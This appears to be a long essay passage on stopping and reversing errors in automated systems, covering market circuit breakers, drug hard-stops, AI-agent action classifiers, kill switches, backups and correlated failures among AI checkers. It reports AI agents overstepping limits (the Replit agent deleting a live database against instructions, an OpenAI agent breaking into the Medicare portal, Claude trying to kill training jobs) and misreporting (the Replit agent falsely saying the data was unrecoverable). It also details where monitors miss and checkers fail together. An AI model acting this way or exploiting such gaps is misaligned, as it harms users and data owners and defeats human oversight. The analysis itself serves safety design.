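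Before the real test begins, testers should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. This is the most direct way to learn whether a limit is in force. A single attempt to reach an outside website would probably have exposed the open connection in January. A flaw like the one in OpenAI's sandbox is much harder to find because nobody knew about it, but a model that can exploit such flaws may also be the best tool for finding them beforehand.

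## Automatic stops and reversal afterwards

An automatic stop, such as the text allowance that ended the Claude Opus 4.6 test run, has four parts: a quantity to measure, a threshold, an action to take when the quantity crosses it, and a rule about who may restart the system. A boiler's cut-off measures the water temperature and closes the gas valve at, say, 95 °C. On many boilers, the gas then stays off until a person presses a reset button. If the cut-off reset itself whenever the water cooled, a boiler with a broken pump would repeatedly overheat, shut down and restart.

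A stop can come too late, or it can come when nothing is wrong. Take the trading program that loses $1,000 a second, and suppose a stop triggers once the loss reaches $50,000 but needs two seconds to take effect. The firm loses $52,000. In general,

loss = threshold + rate of loss × delay

A lower threshold would save money here, but a healthy program might lose $20,000 on a bad morning and earn it back by the afternoon. A stop at $15,000 would shut it down unnecessarily. Unnecessary stops can also cause damage. If the boiler's cut-off triggers by mistake in January while the owner is away, the pipes may freeze and burst.

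Let q be the chance that something is really wrong when the quantity crosses the threshold, H the harm that stopping would prevent, and C the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is worthwhile if

q·H > (1 − q)·C

If a needless stop costs $10,000 and a real failure costs $1 million, stopping pays whenever q is above about 1%. A well-chosen automatic stop could therefore be wrong 98 times in 100, and the people it interrupts would be tempted to turn it off.

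### The Flash Crash

At 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, an American mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall in the market. E-minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed what happened in a joint report that September.

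The company set its algorithm to target sales equal to 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, without limits on price or time. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and then resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster, although few investors were buying contracts to keep.

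By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. Buy orders in the E-mini market had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The fall had also reached the stock market, because some firms were buying the cheap futures and selling shares, or funds that track the same index, to profit from the difference in price.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had programmed them to do this when the next trades would set off a chain of automatic sell orders and push the price outside a preset range. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

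Many individual shares, however, kept falling. Trading firms' own automatic stops had taken their systems out of the market when prices moved too far, and staff were working out whether it was safe to go back in. Each firm had good reason to pause, but with so many gone, almost nobody was left to buy. The only remaining offers for some shares were "stub quotes", prices far from the market that dealers posted as a formality and never expected to trade at.

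More than 300 stocks and funds moved over 60% from their recent prices, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*. Some sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000. Broad market indexes dropped more than 5% in five minutes and recovered almost all of it in the next 90 seconds, while individual stocks took about 20 minutes to recover. The stock market's emergency halts never triggered because they required a fall of at least 10%, and the Dow Jones index fell about 9%.

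### How much the pause explains

The E-mini price stopped falling when the five-second pause began, which is strong evidence that the pause helped. The regulators found that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the pause. This may be because buy orders could collect while trading was stopped, so sellers no longer faced an almost empty market. Five seconds is barely long enough for a person to understand what is on the screen, but trading software can respond well within that time.

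But this happened only once, and nobody can know what the price would have done without the pause. Extreme moments tend not to last, so a stop triggered by one will often come just before a recovery. The price had also fallen a long way in a few minutes without any news to justify it, which would have attracted bargain hunters even without the pause. The mutual fund company's algorithm kept selling for about six more minutes while prices rose, so the pause didn't work by removing the original seller.

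The pause probably interrupted the chain of sales in the futures market. It can't fully explain the recovery, because many shares reached their lowest prices after the futures had turned around, and they recovered only as firms came back and posted sensible prices again. The cause of the crash is also in some doubt. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash, and researchers disagree about how much those orders contributed.

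### Trading halts in the United States

The SEC banned stub quotes in November 2010, so dealers must now keep their quotes within a reasonable range of the going price, according to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* by SIFMA, a securities industry trade association. American exchanges also have two kinds of circuit breaker, which halt trading when prices move too far.

The first kind covers individual shares. Exchanges calculate a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5%, 10% or 20% either way, and block trades outside it. If a share has averaged $50 and has a 5% band, nobody can sell it for less than $47.50. This rule would have prevented a $40 share from selling for a penny in 2010. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share halts for five minutes.

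The second kind halts the whole stock market when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% threshold halted trading four times in March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices swung more just after each halt and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The researchers concluded that the halts helped stabilise the market. Someone who cared mainly about calm prices in the first minutes after a halt could judge them less favourably.

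### What 8,896 European halts show

*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the EU's securities regulator ESMA, covers 8,896 halts in individual shares and funds between April and December 2016. A typical halt lasted about four minutes. The paper compares volatility (how much the price moved around) and the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) just before and just after each halt. A wide spread makes trading more expensive.

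| Average change after a halt, in basis points | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | +0.39 | −0.36 | −1.70 |
| Spread | +3.44 | +1.84 | +0.79 |

A basis point is a hundredth of one percent, or half a cent on a €50 share. The ten-minute fall in volatility amounted to less than a cent on such a share, and the two-minute rise was too small to distinguish from chance. Spreads widened by almost two cents at first and then narrowed. In ordinary conditions, trading seems to have been slightly less volatile and slightly more expensive after halts.

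These averages leave out many of the most dramatic cases, because the researchers excluded halts that came within ten minutes of another on the same share. They needed normal trading before and after each halt for the comparison. They looked separately at 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the EU, when more than half of the halts came that close together. That day, volatility fell by about 16 basis points in the ten minutes after halts, and spreads narrowed by about 33 basis points.

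The larger effect on a bad day is encouraging, but the study has no control group, so the market might have calmed down by itself. The researchers considered using shares that had almost reached their thresholds as controls, but only about half of the exchanges disclose their thresholds. They also considered similar shares that kept trading, but a halt can affect those too.

Halts could also do harm by delaying prices from reflecting real news. If a company announces that its best-selling drug doesn't work, its shares ought to fall, and a halt only makes investors wait. To test this, Guillaumie and colleagues looked at the auction that usually ends a halt, in which the exchange collects orders and sets one price for all of them. Their main equation is

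ln(P_auction / P_last) = α + β·ε

P_last is the last price before the halt and P_auction is the price from the auction. ε is the price change from ten minutes before the halt to ten minutes after it, minus the change predicted from the trend before the halt. The auction price reflects all the new information if β is 1 and none of it if β is 0.

They found a β of 0.34 for halt auctions. Suppose a share falls from €50 to €48 before a halt, the earlier trend predicts that it will stay at €48, and ten minutes after the halt it is at €49. On average, the auction would have set a price of about €48.34, roughly a third of the way from €48 to €49. For ordinary midday auctions, β was only 0.12. Halts therefore didn't seem to stop prices from reflecting news, though this doesn't show that they worked faster than uninterrupted trading.

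### When people expect the stop

Investors who fear a halt may rush to sell before it starts, and so trigger it. Researchers call this the magnet effect. China introduced market-wide halts on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both happened on the first trading day and again three days later, when the market closed half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rules that evening.

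The two thresholds were close together, so investors who came back after the first pause had good reason to think they might soon be locked in for the day. But the market was already under stress, and it might have fallen as far without the rules. Guillaumie and colleagues also cite a study of American shares, by Brogaard and Roshak, that found no magnet effect. The SEC introduced halts for single shares in stages, so the researchers could compare shares that had them with shares that didn't yet. This comparison is better evidence about such halts than the Chinese episode is, though it may not apply to the closure of a whole market.

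A halt triggered by a price threshold also stops investors from selling whether they are panicking or need cash to pay a debt that afternoon.

### A drug alert that was hard to override

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals to test the effect of software that stops a prescription instead of just warning about it. They chose the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic Septra, which together greatly increase the risk of bleeding. They assigned 1,981 clinicians either to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened, or to a "nearly" hard stop, in which the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine described the certification process as deliberately inconvenient.

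The researchers counted an alert as a success if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts with the hard stop (57%), compared with 20 of 148 under usual practice (14%). An ethics board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the stop would so obviously work that withholding it from half the patients would be wrong.

Six months later the board ended the trial. Four patients in the hard-stop group had gone without a drug they needed, two without the antibiotic and two without warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. It isn't clear how much harm the delays did. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quoted Strom as saying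 the stop "actually hurt people".

If the usual 14% success rate had applied to the 194 hard-stop alerts, about 26 would have succeeded instead of 111. The stop therefore prevented about 85 risky orders and caused four delays, or roughly 21 prevented orders per delay. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled seriously, which the trial didn't measure. The stop prevented eight or nine serious bleeds if the rate would have been one in ten, but probably none if it would have been one in 200.

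About 300 patients a year at the two hospitals get both drugs, sometimes for good reasons, such as an infection in someone with HIV. The same kind of stop works better where legitimate exceptions are rarer. Hardly any trader needs to sell $444 billion of shares in one order, so a hard block on that amount would have stopped almost no legitimate orders at Citigroup.

### Blocking an agent's commands

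The automated check that replaces approval requests in Claude Code judges actions one at a time and can stop them. It doesn't apply to reading files or editing the user's own project. For riskier actions, such as running commands, an AI model called a classifier first gives a quick yes or no. If the classifier flags an action, a second stage reasons through it more carefully and can let it go ahead. Anthropic tested both stages on records of real and artificial actions.

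| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real "overeager" actions wrongly allowed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks wrongly allowed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user wanted, for instance when an agent asked to "clean up old branches" deletes branches (parallel versions of a program) on a shared server. The second stage cut false alarms to about a twentieth but more than doubled misses. For an engineer whose agent takes 500 harmless actions a day, it would reduce needless blocks from about 42 to two.

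The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change to a program hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the program's history.

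The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to label a harmful command safe. This should help prevent mistakes like the one in the Mythos 5 incident, where a monitoring program accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. But without the explanations, the classifier may not be able to tell whether the agent looked up a file's name or made it up.

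In August 2026 Anthropic reported further tests, in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had attacked the classifier with artificial examples. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic didn't report a new false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether the classifier now also blocks more harmless work.

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, human approval would have added little to the classifier. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed, so adding their approval would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Careful engineers with their own data at risk might catch more, and the company still recommends that people review changes to important live systems themselves.

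False alarms do relatively little harm here, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. The threshold can therefore be more cautious, and people have less reason to turn the protection off. They often did so when Claude Code relied on approval requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips those requests.

### Kill switches

After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code asks the user to approve actions instead. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the program ends. Ending the program is a kill switch, a control that halts everything a system is doing at once. A person can also operate a kill switch, as when a trading firm cancels all its waiting orders and blocks new ones.

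Stopping a system doesn't by itself make it safe. If Knight Capital had used a kill switch after ten minutes, it would still have owned the shares it had bought by then, and their price could have fallen further. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old place and some in the new one. Designers therefore need to decide beforehand what state the system should stop in and how someone will restart it.

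A kill switch also has to work when the system it controls is misbehaving. An agent that can edit its own settings might disable the switch, perhaps only because the switch interfered with its task. Under Anthropic's default rules, the classifier should block agents from changing their own permissions or turning off the logs of their actions.

### Detection, containment and restoration

When a stop comes too late, people may still be able to reverse some of the harm. They have to notice it, stop it from spreading, and then put things back as they were. Engineers call these steps detection, containment and restoration.

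Backups show how much the first step affects the last. If a company copies its database every night, restoring last night's copy loses whatever people entered since then, on average half a day's work. Companies also delete old backups to save space. If this one keeps them for 30 days, restoration works only if

time until someone notices < 30 days

A small error might be harder to undo than a large one. If an agent deletes the whole customer database, someone will probably catch it within minutes, when customers can't log in. But if it corrupts one address in a thousand, the error could go unnoticed for months, and by then every remaining backup would contain the wrong addresses.

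The backups also have to be out of the agent's reach. In the storage example, an agent that deletes last year's backups doesn't interrupt anyone's work, but it removes the means of correcting the next mistake.

### Cancelling trades

After the Flash Crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The harm was unusually easy to reverse because a trade is a computer record and the exchanges knew who was on each side. At that time, buyers and sellers exchanged money and shares only three days after a trade, so most of them had nothing to return.

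The exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from the price at 2:40 pm. If a share was worth $50 at 2:40, a purchase at $19 was cancelled but one at $21 stood. Any threshold would have treated similar trades differently, but the exchanges chose this one after the crash, so traders couldn't have known about it when they acted.

Cancelling one trade can also turn another into a loss. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of these shares at $19 and sold them a few minutes later at $45. The exchanges cancelled the purchase but not the sale, which was only 10% below the earlier price of $50. The trader then had to deliver 1,000 shares without owning any. If the price had returned to $50, buying them would have cost $5,000 more than the sale brought in. Traders who expect this may stay out of the next crash, when the market most needs buyers.

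The exchanges later adopted clearer rules about which trades they would cancel. This made buying in a crash less risky, but it limited which trades could be cancelled to help a firm that had caused one. When Knight Capital's software ran out of control in 2012, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight bore the losses on the rest.

### The database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, an online programming service. He had told the agent not to make any more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

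The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, and recovered the database. Someone who had believed the agent might have given up or started to rebuild the records by hand. An agent that has just made a serious mistake is a poor source on whether anyone can fix it. Replit could have avoided the confusion by keeping the recovery function separate from the agent and easy to find.

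Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate the databases programmers experiment with from the ones their customers use. This would prevent the same error from reaching live data, which is better than restoring the data afterwards.

Even good backups would not prevent every loss. Anthropic described a case where Claude tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 computing units and delete jobs that were training AI models on hundreds of chips. The classifier blocked the commands. If it had missed them, engineers could probably have restarted the training from the last saved point, but they would have lost the computing time spent since then.

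### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It ran commands on the server through a public page without logging in, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post based mainly on The Guardian's reporting and OpenAI's account. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Three other government systems were potentially affected, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

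OpenAI discovered the break-in in mid-August, when it reviewed old test and training records after the Hugging Face incident. It finished investigating before it told anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox that staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked once a day. Someone read the email the next day. The agency informed Australia's cybersecurity service on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

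The government therefore learned of the break-in 84 days after it happened. For about eight of those twelve weeks, nobody seems to have known about it, including OpenAI. Better monitoring could have shortened that period. OpenAI then chose to complete its investigation before telling the government, which took the remaining four weeks, and has since accepted that it should have shared its early findings. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The Australian side was also slow, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) found delays and worries in officials' emails and text messages.

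The delay mattered most for containment. The agent had finished long before, but the weakness it had used was presumably still there. Until the agency knew about it, a criminal could have got in the same way. Even a one-sentence early warning would have let the agency take the page offline.

Restoration hardly applies to a case like this, because a company can replace a file that an agent deleted but cannot undo an outsider's reading of one. OpenAI could delete its copies, but the government would have to trust that it had found them all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, so the damage seems to have been small. If the agent had copied a million medical histories, they could have spread during the same 84 days.

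### Harm that nobody can reverse

A crew can abort some missiles, such as the Patriot's, before they hit, but may have only seconds to do so. Once a missile hits, the strike can't be reversed, though an army can apologise to an affected family and pay compensation.

Drugs fall in between, because doctors can't take back an injection but can sometimes block its effect. Digoxin has an antidote made of antibodies that bind to the drug in the blood, and vitamin K counteracts warfarin. Both take time to work, and somebody first has to recognise that the drug is causing the patient's symptoms, rather than the illness being treated. An antidote given after an hour may save a patient with an irregular heartbeat, but if the heart has already stopped, it can't repair the brain damage caused by lack of oxygen.

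## Which interventions reduce catastrophic loss

When an error does its damage through many small acts, people can stop it partway, cap the damage or undo some of it afterwards. One formula covers all of these:

loss = min(rate × (t_notice + t_decide + t_stop), limit) × (1 − share reversed)

The rate is the harm per minute, and t_decide includes the time needed to understand the problem. "Min" means the smaller of the two amounts in the brackets, so if there is no limit, only the delay matters.

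Knight Capital's runaway software lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate the formula gives:

| Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|
| 45 minutes to stop, no enforced limit | $460 million |
| Half the delay | $230 million |
| Full delay, but exchanges reverse half the loss | $230 million |
| Full delay, with an enforced $20 million limit | $20 million |
| Half the delay and the $20 million limit | $20 million |
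| One minute to stop, no limit | $10 million |

These figures are illustrative. Knight's loss didn't grow by the same amount each minute, because it came from unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion that the firm had to get rid of. A real limit would also let a little more through while it took effect. But the comparison holds for a wide range of loss rates. Once the $20 million limit is in place, a faster response saves money only if staff can stop the software within two minutes.

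Growing at their average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed Knight's unenforced $2 million limit in about a second. The SEC found that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving its router with the orders entering it. Customers had sent 212 orders and the router sent out millions, so even a crude comparison would have shown the fault.

A person approving each customer's order would have caught nothing, because all 212 were legitimate. Approving each order that the router sent would have prevented the loss only by halting the business, since one person spending five seconds on each of a million orders would need 58 days without sleep. Requiring approval a few days earlier, when a technician installed the new code, would have helped far more. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event.

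### Tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "tight coupling" for systems in which one event quickly forces the next. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* lists the signs: delay isn't possible, the steps have a fixed order, only one method works, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a failing part from the rest, whereas a university is loosely coupled because it can replace an absent teacher or retract a mistaken decision.

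Knight's router was tightly coupled to the exchanges, so a wrong order could become a trade before anyone saw it. When systems are tightly coupled, every minute of delay in stopping an error adds to the losses. The five-second pause during the Flash Crash briefly loosened the coupling.

Perrow's theory also depends on complexity, meaning that small failures can interact in ways nobody foresaw. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, four failures combined. The operators could easily have handled any one of them, but together the failures produced misleading readings. The operators followed their training and made things worse. About two hours passed before someone who had just arrived understood enough to prevent a complete meltdown. In such a system, t_decide can be longest when the least time is available.

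Perrow concluded that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the most dangerous ones. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, called this too pessimistic. They wanted engineers to remove hazards and loosen the coupling, as air traffic control does by keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time. Perrow also recommended looser coupling, so the two sides disagree mainly about how often it is achievable.

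Making an AI agent's deletions reversible can be quite easy. If its delete command moves files to a holding folder for 30 days, the company pays for some extra storage and has a month to notice a mistake and restore the files.

### One act that nobody can undo

Where an act really is irreversible, the amount of harm per minute matters less than the chance that the act happens at all. Suppose an agent takes N actions, each with a probability p of being disastrous, and a check catches a share c of the disastrous ones. Then

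chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p(1 − c))^N

As an illustration, let p be 1 in 100,000 and N be 100,000.

| Share of disastrous actions caught | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 1% |

The paid testers in Anthropic's coding study refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. If those rates applied here, requiring the testers' approval would cut the chance of catastrophic loss only from 63% to 58%, while the automated check would cut it to about 10%.

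If a company adds a check that catches 90% of disasters but then feels reassured and gives its agents ten times as much work, the chance of catastrophic loss goes back to 63% by the same formula. Using an agent that makes disastrous mistakes a tenth as often reduces the risk as much as the check does.

The formula contains no time to notice or decide, so supervision adds nothing to c when the act is over before anyone can react.

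### When two checks miss the same error

Two checks that each miss 10% of disasters will together miss only 1%, provided their failures are independent. If the failures are related, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the shares that each check misses and r is the correlation between their misses. With two 10% miss rates this simplifies to 1% + 9% × r. If r is 1, the checks always fail together and the second one is useless.

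*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured r for pairs of AI models that judged the same true or false claims. When verdicts were read from the models' internal activity by one method, r averaged 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. At those values, two checks that each have a 10% miss rate would both fail 4.2% or 3.3% of the time. In the example with 100,000 actions, the chance of a disaster would be about 4% or 3% instead of 1%.

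Choosing a checker from another model family therefore seems to help a little, but it made hardly any difference in the tests. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a second checker's accuracy probably matters more than which company made it.

Software engineers met the same problem decades ago. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities separately wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program passed more than 99% of a million tests, but two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. People working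 separately tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. In this experiment, for example, several programmers made the same mistake about when three points lie on a straight line.

More checkers don't necessarily solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

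effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 human readers, so some of the 51 may be ambiguous sentences.

Testing checkers in pairs can also underestimate how often the whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2%. Using more accurate models may not fix this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they were more likely to share errors.

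Nurses often have to check high-risk drugs in pairs. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital study in which nurses did more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of those were fully independent. Usually the second nurse already knew the first one's answer, and such checks brought no significant benefit. The review found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces drug errors in general. A second nurse who works out the dose from the patient's weight before seeing the first nurse's figure has a much better chance of finding a mistake.

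### A ranking for four kinds of error

The order below is a judgement based on the two formulas and the cases. It assumes that each safeguard is in force and reasonably well designed.

| Kind of error | Example | Interventions, most useful first |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and repeated | A trading program sends unwanted orders | Preset limit, automatic stop, supervision, reversal, approval |
| Single and irreversible | An agent deletes the only copy of a database | Preset limit, automatic stop, approval, supervision, reversal |
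| Slow and hidden | An agent corrupts ten customer records a day | Supervision by regular audit, reversal, automatic stop, preset limit, approval |
| Wrong goal approved at the start | An officer orders a strike using old data | Second approval of the goal, preset limit, supervision, automatic stop, reversal |

Preset limits are the most effective intervention against fast, repeated errors because they work even if nobody notices a problem. Automatic stops are almost as effective, but they have to detect that something is wrong. Human supervision ended Knight Capital's loss, but very late, and the exchanges reversed trades in only six stocks.

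The best limit on a single irreversible act is to make it impossible. An agent without permission to delete databases can't delete one, so c is 100% for that act as long as the permission settings are right. Approval ranks above supervision here because it comes before the act.

Much of this order reverses for slow, hidden errors. Ten bad records a day look like ordinary work, so they won't reach a spending cap or trigger an alarm, and a person approving them one at a time would probably notice nothing odd. If the company has 100,000 records and discovers the problem by chance after 200 days, 2,000 of them will be wrong. If staff instead compare 1,000 random records with the original documents every month, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 300 bad records at the first audit. They can then repair the damage if they have kept backups from before it began.

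Even when the goal is wrong, every later step may be correct, as with the trader who typed 600,000 shares instead of 60,000. The most useful intervention is to have a second person check the goal against another source, such as the client's original message or a recent photograph of the target. A preset limit helps only when the mistake is extreme, as Citigroup's was.

*RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, a patient-safety guide from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, ranks measures higher when they depend less on people remembering to do something correctly. Its "stronger" actions include tubes that fit only the right connector. Computer alerts and two nurses calculating a dose independently are "intermediate". Warning labels, training and one nurse reviewing another's calculation are "weaker".

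This agrees well with the ranking for fast errors and for irreversible ones. But the guide also lists barcode scanning among the stronger actions, even though scanning confirmed the order for 39 pills, so a single ranking for all errors can be misleading.

### Harm from the safeguards themselves

A safeguard can cause an accident. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for extra safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. At Three Mile Island, one of the four failures was in a newly installed safety device. Perrow took such cases as evidence that precautions add complexity and so create new ways to fail.

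More often, safeguards do harm by blocking good actions. Suppose a check wrongly blocks 1% of an agent's 100,000 harmless actions, and each block costs $200 in lost time, for a total of $200,000. If p is 1 in 100,000, a check that catches 90% of disasters prevents 0.9 of a disaster on average, so it pays for itself if a disaster costs more than about $222,000. The check is clearly worth using for a customer database but not for a folder of drafts. In medicine, a wrong block may harm a patient, as when the hard stop on warfarin and Septra left four patients without a drug they needed.

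Dulac and colleagues accept that backup systems can backfire, and rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a design safe. They prefer removing the hazard. If an agent never needs the backup folder for its work, removing its access blocks no legitimate action and makes it unnecessary to build a monitor that judges each deletion there.

### Estimates from very few disasters

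For rare disasters, p and c are usually unknown, though the worked examples treat them as known. After 100,000 actions without a disaster, p could be close to zero or as high as about 3 in 100,000. The chance of at least one disaster in the next 100,000 unchecked actions could therefore be anywhere from near zero to 95%. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* makes a related criticism of Perrow's theory, which is that a clean record can't refute it because an accident could still happen later.

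The share of disasters that a check catches is just as uncertain. If a check stops all 30 staged disasters in a test, its true catch rate could still be as low as about 90%. Real disasters may also look different from staged ones. Even Chen's result, which concerns ordinary maths mistakes, is based on 17 shared failures, and the true rate could plausibly be from 3.0% to 8.1%.

Researchers can detect some of the errors that checkers share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two checkers accept both claims, they must share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of shared errors, but it misses any case where both checkers accept only the false claim.

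Near misses give more data than disasters. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. According to Perrow, they were less deadly because other conditions were missing, such as a large, unwarned population nearby. Seventeen events are enough to estimate how often dangerous releases happen, but not how often one will happen when the wind is blowing towards a crowded neighbourhood.

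Knight Capital also had a near miss ten months before its collapse. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote prices on a Monday morning, and the firm lost almost $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but the SEC found that the firm didn't consider more broadly whether it could block erroneous orders from any of its systems. An enforced limit on all its systems would have capped the next loss without anyone having to estimate how likely that loss was.

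## Whether the three labels mislead

Knight Capital's staff were on the loop in August 2012, because they could watch the router trade and shut it down. The label is accurate, but it doesn't show that the firm lacked an enforced limit, which mattered more than the staff's role. Some critics think people should drop the labels because they leave out too much.

An imaginary hospital system that gives insulin by pump to tube-fed patients can help test their arguments. Once an hour, a sensor measures each patient's blood sugar, and software estimates where the level is heading, chooses a new insulin rate and sends it to the pump. Changes of up to one unit an hour take effect at once, though a nurse can stop the pump. Larger changes need the nurse's approval first. The software has no information about the feeding tube.

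At 2:00 a.m. the software proposes raising a patient's insulin rate from three units an hour to five, and the nurse agrees. At 2:05 the feeding tube blocks. The pump keeps delivering enough insulin for a patient who is being fed, and by the next test at 3:00 the patient's blood sugar could be low enough to cause a seizure.

The nurse is in the loop for the large change, on the loop for small ones and out of the loop for the blood test. All three labels are correct, but they wouldn't lead anyone to ask about the tube.

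### Disagreements about where the loop is

The right label for a machine depends on which task people have in mind, as with the AMRAAM missile. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) makes the same point about a lift, which has no human in the loop if the task is to move between floors, but has one if the task includes choosing the floor.

People sometimes disagree about which label applies even when they have the same task in mind. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to accompany a crewed fighter, whose pilot would direct them the way a coach calls plays in American football. DiNapoli says such a pilot might seem to be on the loop, but notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

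Stating which action a label refers to, and at what moment, removes most of this confusion. DiNapoli expects the loop to become harder to identify as AI becomes more general. Labeling will certainly take longer, because an agent that runs 500 varied commands a day needs more than one label. But "control" and "judgment", the words critics prefer, have the same problem. For example, the nurse controls whether the pump runs but has much less control over whether the dose is right.

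### A person who only presses the button

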